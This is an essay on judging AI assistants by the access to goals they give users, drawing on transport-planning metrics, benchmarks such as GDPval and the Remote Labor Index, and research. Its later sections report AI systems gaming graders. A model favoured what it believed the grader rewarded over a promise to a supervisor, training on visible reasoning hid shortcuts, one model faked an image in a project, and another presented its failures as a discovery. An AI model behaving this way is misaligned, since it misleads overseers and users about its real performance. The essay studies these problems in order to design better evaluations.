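AI can also control traffic, and the reward its designers choose then directly affects who waits. Suppose eight cars with one person each are approaching a junction on the main road, while a bus with 40 people approaches from a side street. The signal has to hold one group for 30 seconds.

| | Vehicles queuing | Total vehicle delay | Total delay to people |
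| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the bus | 1 | 30 seconds | 1,200 seconds |
| Hold the cars | 8 | 240 seconds | 240 seconds |

A signal controller rewarded for reducing queues or vehicle delay, or for the number of vehicles passing the junction, would favour the cars over the bus. Rewarding it for reducing delay to people, or for the number of people carried, would favour the bus. None of these rewards measures access, but that matters less for timing signals than for planning. Counting people instead of vehicles would remove the worst distortion.

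Navigation apps generally look for the quickest or cheapest route for one driver and treat other traffic as fixed. Lorente Martínez argues in *When Accidents Become Design Choices* that this encourages rat-running, where drivers avoid a congested main road by cutting through residential streets. Each driver may save time, but residents face more danger, and the traffic that rejoins the main road can slow everyone down.

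Lorente Martínez proposes that apps keep the driver's own journey as the main goal but also count the burden on other people when comparing routes. Apps could do this with an artificial currency that drivers could not buy, but would earn by taking routes that helped traffic flow and spend when they were in a hurry. Researchers have simulated such a scheme on a two-road network, where it achieved the best overall result. A company has little reason to adopt the proposal alone, since drivers would switch to a rival with faster routes. The proposal would still measure the cost of travel, so it would improve the existing target without replacing it with access.

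Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, comes closer to an access target in a discussion of self-driving fleets. A company that routes thousands of vehicles influences how easily people can reach food, jobs and schools, and in the long run where they choose to live. Gilbert therefore argues that designers should decide openly which of these effects to measure, make those effects targets for the routing software, and revise the targets as the public responds. If designers leave an effect out of the model, the software will still produce it, but nobody will be controlling it.

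One of Gilbert's suggested targets concerns healthy food. It relies on the assumption that residents will go to a good food shop if the trip takes only a little longer than the trip to the nearest bad one. A home passes if the extra time is below some limit. Gilbert acknowledges that this would be easy to game. If the limit is 10 minutes, the supermarket is 25 minutes away and a fast-food restaurant is 10 minutes away, the extra time is 15 minutes and the home fails. The software could make it pass by cutting the supermarket trip to 19 minutes, or by slowing the restaurant trip to 16, which would not make the supermarket any easier to reach.

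An ordinary gravity score would not reward the second method, because a longer journey can never raise it. The flaw comes from using the difference between two journeys to predict what people will choose. Gilbert still thinks a crude proxy is better than ignoring the effect, and compares the task to creating the Human Development Index, which encouraged economists to look beyond national income. A crude proxy is reasonable for deciding what to monitor, but it is riskier as a target for software to optimise, because the software could arrive at the slower restaurant trip without anyone intending it.

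Gilbert offers these measures as starting points for other researchers to refine. The same list of possible targets includes both an access measure, the number of destinations people can reach on foot, and an older measure, the level of service (LOS) on roads at the busiest hour.

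## Designing an AI evaluation on the access model, and the objections

A search engine finds documents and a recommender suggests films, so it is fairly clear what their users should be able to reach. But people use a general assistant for help with tax returns, rashes, broken spreadsheets and much else. An evaluator measuring access therefore has to start by listing users' goals, much as a transport planner starts by listing destinations.

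### Five steps and a formula

1. List the goals. Ask a sample of people what they were trying to get done the last few times they needed help, whether or not they used AI. Write each goal as a result that somebody else can check, such as "submitted a correct tax return".
2. Weight the goals by how often people have them and how much they matter.
3. Set a budget of time and money for each goal.
4. Divide users into groups, give people in each group the assistant, and measure how many reach each goal within the budget.
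5. Subtract the share who reach it without the assistant, using whatever they would otherwise have used.

The formula is:

Added access = s₁ · w₁ · (p₁₁ − q₁₁) + s₁ · w₂ · (p₁₂ − q₁₂) + s₂ · w₁ · (p₂₁ − q₂₁) + …

Here s₁ is the first group's share of all users and w₂ is the weight of the second goal. The chance that someone in the first group reaches the second goal is p₁₂ with the assistant and q₁₂ without it. The shares add up to 1, and so do the weights.

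Step 5 raises Levine's "compared-to-what?" question again, because without the assistant many people would now use a rival. An evaluator could compare the assistant both with a rival and with having no AI at all. A buyer choosing between products needs the first comparison, while a government asking what AI does for its citizens needs the second.

The time budget can change which system looks better. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at about 40 minutes per task in simulations. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. If users had only an hour per task, many of the older model's successes would probably come too late, and the gap would be wider than 7 points.

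Price limits access in the same way. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) gives Google's Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra the same score of 53 on a general index of ability, at average costs of $1.99 and $3.26 per task. Google's price included a 50% launch discount, and without it the cost would be $3.98. A user with $3 to spend on a typical task could afford only Google's model during the promotion and neither model afterwards.

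### An invented example

In an example where all the numbers are invented, assistant A scores 92% on a popular benchmark and assistant B scores 86%. A answers immediately and at length, while B asks a few questions first and then gives a shorter answer. Of the users, 30% are practised and 70% are occasional. The budget for each goal is one hour and $2.

| Group and goal | Share × weight | Succeed without either | With A | With B |
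| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Practised: correct tax return | 0.12 | 70% | 90% | 84% |
| Practised: right response to a health problem | 0.12 | 50% | 70% | 66% |
| Practised: repaired spreadsheet | 0.06 | 60% | 95% | 85% |
| Occasional: correct tax return | 0.28 | 50% | 54% | 66% |
| Occasional: right response to a health problem | 0.28 | 45% | 43% | 55% |
| Occasional: repaired spreadsheet | 0.14 | 20% | 40% | 50% |
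| Added access, in percentage points | | | 10.3 | 16.6 |

A adds less than B overall, despite its higher benchmark score. Practised users, who know what to tell A, gain 23 points from it and 17 from B. Occasional users gain only 4.8 points from A, compared with 16.4 from B, and A makes them slightly worse at handling health problems.

The result depends on who the users are. A would do better if more than about 66% of them were practised. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question about an AI system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. A single total doesn't show how each group of users fares, so an evaluator should publish the results for each group as well.

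The trials with users, particularly the Oxford one, make such a reversal plausible. Tests without users also provide some evidence. Roig (2025), in *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark*, tested 35 model configurations on office chores such as extracting figures from files and databases, and found that rankings on standard benchmarks predicted the results poorly. Roig works for a company that was promoting its own benchmark, and most of the models are now old.

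The evaluation would need a lot of people. By the usual statistical standards, telling a 50% success rate from a 60% one takes about 390 attempts under each condition. With six rows and three conditions, getting that precision in every row would take about 7,000 attempts, roughly three times as many as the Oxford trial collected. The overall totals would need far fewer.

### What GDPval and the Remote Labor Index count

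Two existing evaluations use paid work instead of exam questions. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes OpenAI's test of tasks from 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied the tasks, 220 of which are public. According to Gizmodo, other professionals from the same fields compared the AI's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. At the launch in 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert 47.6% of the time.

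The Remote Labor Index tests AI systems on projects from the freelance market, such as designing a ring or animating an advertisement. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* counts 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's version as at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika et al. (2025) introduced the index, the best system produced acceptable work on 2.5% of projects. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives later results of 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The highest number of accepted projects rose from six to 38 in under eight months.

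| Step | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goals | Tasks that professionals do at work | Projects that clients paid for |
| Weights | Occupations from the largest sectors, with equal numbers of public tasks for each | Every project counts equally |
| Budget | A separate analysis of time and cost | Up to 24 hours, and $50 or $150 per project |
| Success with the system | The AI's work, with no user involved | The AI's work, with no user involved |
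| Success without it | An expert's work is the standard | A professional's work is the standard |

Neither evaluation measures whether different groups of users can get the result, and neither subtracts what those users could do without AI. The average project in the Remote Labor Index took about 25 hours and was worth about $580. If an AI does such a project for $50, the index counts the same success whether the client could already have paid a freelancer and now saves money, or could never have afforded one and can now get the work done.

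The Center for AI Safety allowed $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other two models, because Fable 5 costs more to run and would often have hit the $50 limit. That is reasonable for measuring what a model can do. An access evaluation would instead give every model the same limit, based on what users can spend, and Fable 5 might lose some of its lead.

A system that scored highly on these tests would still leave much of a job undone, because in a workplace somebody has to work out what the task is. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on the tests to go along with real usefulness, but point out that the test tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained.

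Epoch AI, where both of them work, has tried to include some of that by testing models on its own staff's tasks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria for a human employee's work, yet a manager would have rejected or sent back every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer, then presented the failures as a discovery about the models it was testing. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two in the title, and again none met the standard.

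A rejected draft can still help the person who has to fix it, but a pass rate doesn't measure that help. Under the access formula, the draft would count in the system's favor if it let more people finish the job within the budget, and against the system if checking it took longer than doing the work by hand.

### Goals are open-ended and some are harmful

Nobody can list everything people might want from an assistant the way a planner can map every shop in a city. But transport planners don't count every destination either, and many of their measures cover only jobs. An evaluator needs a fair sample of goals, and should keep some of them secret so that developers can't prepare for them.

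Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, work out the mathematics of a similar idea. They treat what a designer wants as a large population of requirements, each with its own test cases and a maximum acceptable failure rate. The developer trains on some requirements, and an evaluator then draws fresh ones at random:

Gap = average violation across all requirements − average violation across the training requirements

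A violation is the square of the amount by which the failure rate exceeds its limit. A large gap means the system does what the designer wants less well than its success in training suggested. Doing better than the limit gets no credit, so a self-driving car cannot make up for hitting pedestrians by staying neatly in its lane. This resembles Martens's proposal to guarantee everyone a sufficient level of access and ignore gains above it.

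Their simplest guarantee needs 8 · ln(4/δ) / ε² fresh requirements, where ε is the acceptable error in the gap and δ is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is 3,506 requirements with 10 cases each. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer would often be enough, but a trial with people could not include thousands of separate goals. A user trial with secret goals can therefore give a rough warning, but a precise estimate would need automatic marking.

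The guarantee also covers only the population that the evaluator samples from, as Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua acknowledge. People with a good assistant attempt things they would not have tried before, as some of METR's developers did, so the evaluator would have to redraw the list periodically. Each time, the evaluator would score both the old and new lists once, as statisticians do when they change the basket of goods in a price index.

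Harm is a more serious difference from transport. A map of access counts a bank as a destination even though a robber could drive there too, and hardly anyone would leave it out for that reason. An assistant that helps someone defraud pensioners contributes much more to the crime than transport does to a robbery. If the evaluator counted every goal that users reached, a system that refused nothing would tend to score best.

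Leaving harmful goals off the list stops them from adding to the score, but it doesn't penalise a system for helping with them. Negative weights would, but they would also let a developer offset help with fraud by improving the system's help with spreadsheets. A separate limit works better: the assistant would have to stay below a maximum rate of helping with each kind of serious harm, and evaluators would compare added access only among systems that passed. Levine similarly prefers to state goals such as clean air separately from access.

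Such a limit is only as reliable as the safety tests behind it, and those often disagree. Refusals also block some legitimate requests, because a nurse may have a good reason to ask about lethal doses and a poisoner can falsely give the same reason. An access score would at least reflect this harm, since p falls when the nurse fails to get an answer.

### What people could do and what they do

Access in transport measures what people could do. If someone can reach 12,000 jobs, planners count all of them as a benefit, even though that person will take only one. With AI, counting possibilities can be badly misleading, as the Oxford trial showed.

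The formula deals with this by using the success rates of real people, including their mistakes. That makes it closer to a measure of outcomes than a transport score is, but also more expensive. A trial in which researchers assign the goals still measures only what people can do when asked. If 55% of occasional users handle a health problem well with the assistant, but only one in ten would think of opening it when they felt ill, most of the possible benefit is lost.

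Reporting the two figures separately is more useful than multiplying them. A low success rate calls for a better assistant, but a low rate of use may mean that nobody knows about the assistant, or that people have good reasons to prefer a doctor. A company that had to raise the combined figure might just push people to use its product more.

### Models change in months

AI trials date quickly, while a road study stays relevant because the road lasts for decades. But the goals, weights and budgets of an AI trial can stay the same for a while, and so can the figures for people without the assistant. So in the invented example, adding a third assistant would take about 2,300 more attempts, not another 7,000.

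Evaluators would like to save more by having software judge the results, but the Center for AI Safety's experience suggests caution. The center built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its pass rate for four older models matched the human judges' 3.3%. The AI judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for the human judges, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator. Anyone who opened the 3D model could see that the picture did not match it, but a judge that cannot use the design software reliably would miss the discrepancy.

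The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer compare versions. People would have to check a sample of its decisions with every new generation of models to use it for measuring absolute success rates.

Rapid change also makes mistakes easier to correct. If a city builds the wrong motorway because of a bad metric, its residents live with it for 50 years. OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and began withdrawing it within days. A company that wrongly chose assistant A could switch to B the next month, provided somebody was measuring the results.

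### Nobody can order the change

California could remove delay from environmental review because it had written the law and agencies had to follow it. No public body has similar authority over the metrics that AI companies use. Even promises to publish results have been hard to enforce. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing the model, apparently breaking voluntary commitments to governments. One of these, made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, was to disclose what its models can and cannot do.

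Large buyers could do some of what a regulator does. A health service that buys an assistant for millions of patients can insist on a trial with patients, and other buyers could use the results. Level of service (LOS) spread across the United States largely through professional habit, but the profession already wanted it. Access measures have been harder to establish, as England's first attempt showed.

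Buyers would also choose weights that suit themselves. An employer cares about its staff's output and has little reason to count the effect on customers or job applicants. LaCroix argues for ongoing institutional processes in which the people affected can contest a system's objectives and how it is evaluated. A planning inquiry is roughly that kind of process, but people who disagree with an AI company's test have nothing comparable.

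### Systems that can pursue their own grade

Unlike a road, an AI system might behave differently while it is being measured, because training can teach it to do whatever scores well. Engineers and developers may adjust the inputs to a road's LOS grade, and new lanes may attract more cars, but a traffic count does not change the road itself.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues studied this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They looked at reinforcement learning, in which a program called the grader scores a model's attempts and the training software makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model is "reward-seeking" to the extent that it bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to spot because it acts exactly like a well-behaved one whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

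Researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI separated the two by changing what models believed. They trained two copies of a model, each on a different set of made-up documents. In one set the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. Stating the preferences in a prompt would have worked less well, because a capable model might not believe them or might recognise a test. Both copies then faced a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

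The models were versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version mostly did what it thought the grader wanted, in both directions. Højmark and colleagues used 14 coding tests to check whether longer training just makes a model more responsive to any instruction it has read about. The documents in these tests described preferences about style, such as which kind of quotation mark to use. As training went on, models increasingly sided with the grader against users or developers, while their choices between two parties other than the grader changed comparatively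 little.

The trend varied from test to test, and a released model would also have had safety training. The result still weakens the case that a better metric solves the problem. A model that does whatever its grader rewards will do so whether the grader rewards right answers or users' success, and a good score will not show whether it would help users when nothing suggested it was being graded. Højmark and colleagues make this point about alignment tests, which are meant to show whether a model does what its developers intend, and it applies equally to tests of access.

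Google has described what can happen when training acts on the evidence developers use to spot a problem. Models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to check whether a model is taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem. To estimate the effect of training on this reasoning, Google analysed an existing run in which the grader could see the reasoning. The run was small and not part of any model Google released. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

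Over the run, words related to shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that usually indicate a shortcut became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model failed to mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who judged the run by the reasoning alone would have concluded that the model had become much more honest. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that exposing the reasoning to the grader caused the drop.

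An access score would have the same weakness if it relied on signs of success. Suppose a tax assistant were rewarded whenever a user wrote "thanks, that's done". It could increase its reward by completing returns correctly, or by sounding so confident that users stopped checking. The flattering version of GPT-4o was a partial example of the second behavior.

### A yardstick or a training objective?

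These cases suggest using an access score only to judge finished systems, not to train them. Choosing the best of 20 finished versions optimizes for the score much less than training on it would, so the company is much less likely to be misled by a flaw in the score.

Access is also hard to train on directly, because training needs a score within seconds or minutes and a tax authority may take months to accept a return. A developer would have to train on a faster prediction of access, such as one from a simulated user or an AI judge, and the model could exploit the prediction's errors. Simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones in the Oxford trial, and the judge for the Remote Labor Index more than doubled the pass rates of new models before any model had been trained on its scores.

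But measuring access only helps a developer choose among systems that already exist. If a company trains all 20 versions on approval clicks, even the best may do little for occasional users. Ellis and colleagues got good results by training a coding assistant on a stand-in for empowerment and then judging it by how people used it. A developer could likewise train on some users' goals and keep other goals, other users and a different method of judging for the final test.

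Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's guarantee depends on this separation, since it holds only if the developer finishes the system before the evaluator draws the fresh requirements. The protection weakens each time a company sees the result, changes the model and tests it again on the same secret goals, because those goals gradually become part of the model's training.

Secret goals should catch a model that learned to handle only the goals it practised on, but they may miss one that learned to work out what any grader wants, because that skill could also help it do well on an unfamiliar goal. Højmark and colleagues warn that widening the range of training may fail for the same reason, and they found that some models recognised even the researchers' own tests of reward-seeking as tests.

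An evaluator therefore needs some results from situations that do not look like a test. The maker of the tax assistant could ask a random sample of ordinary customers, months later and with their consent, whether the tax authority had accepted their returns. If customers like those in the trial succeeded much less often than the trial participants had, the trial might have been unrealistic, or the model might have behaved differently under observation. The company would have good reason to find out which before relying on the score again.
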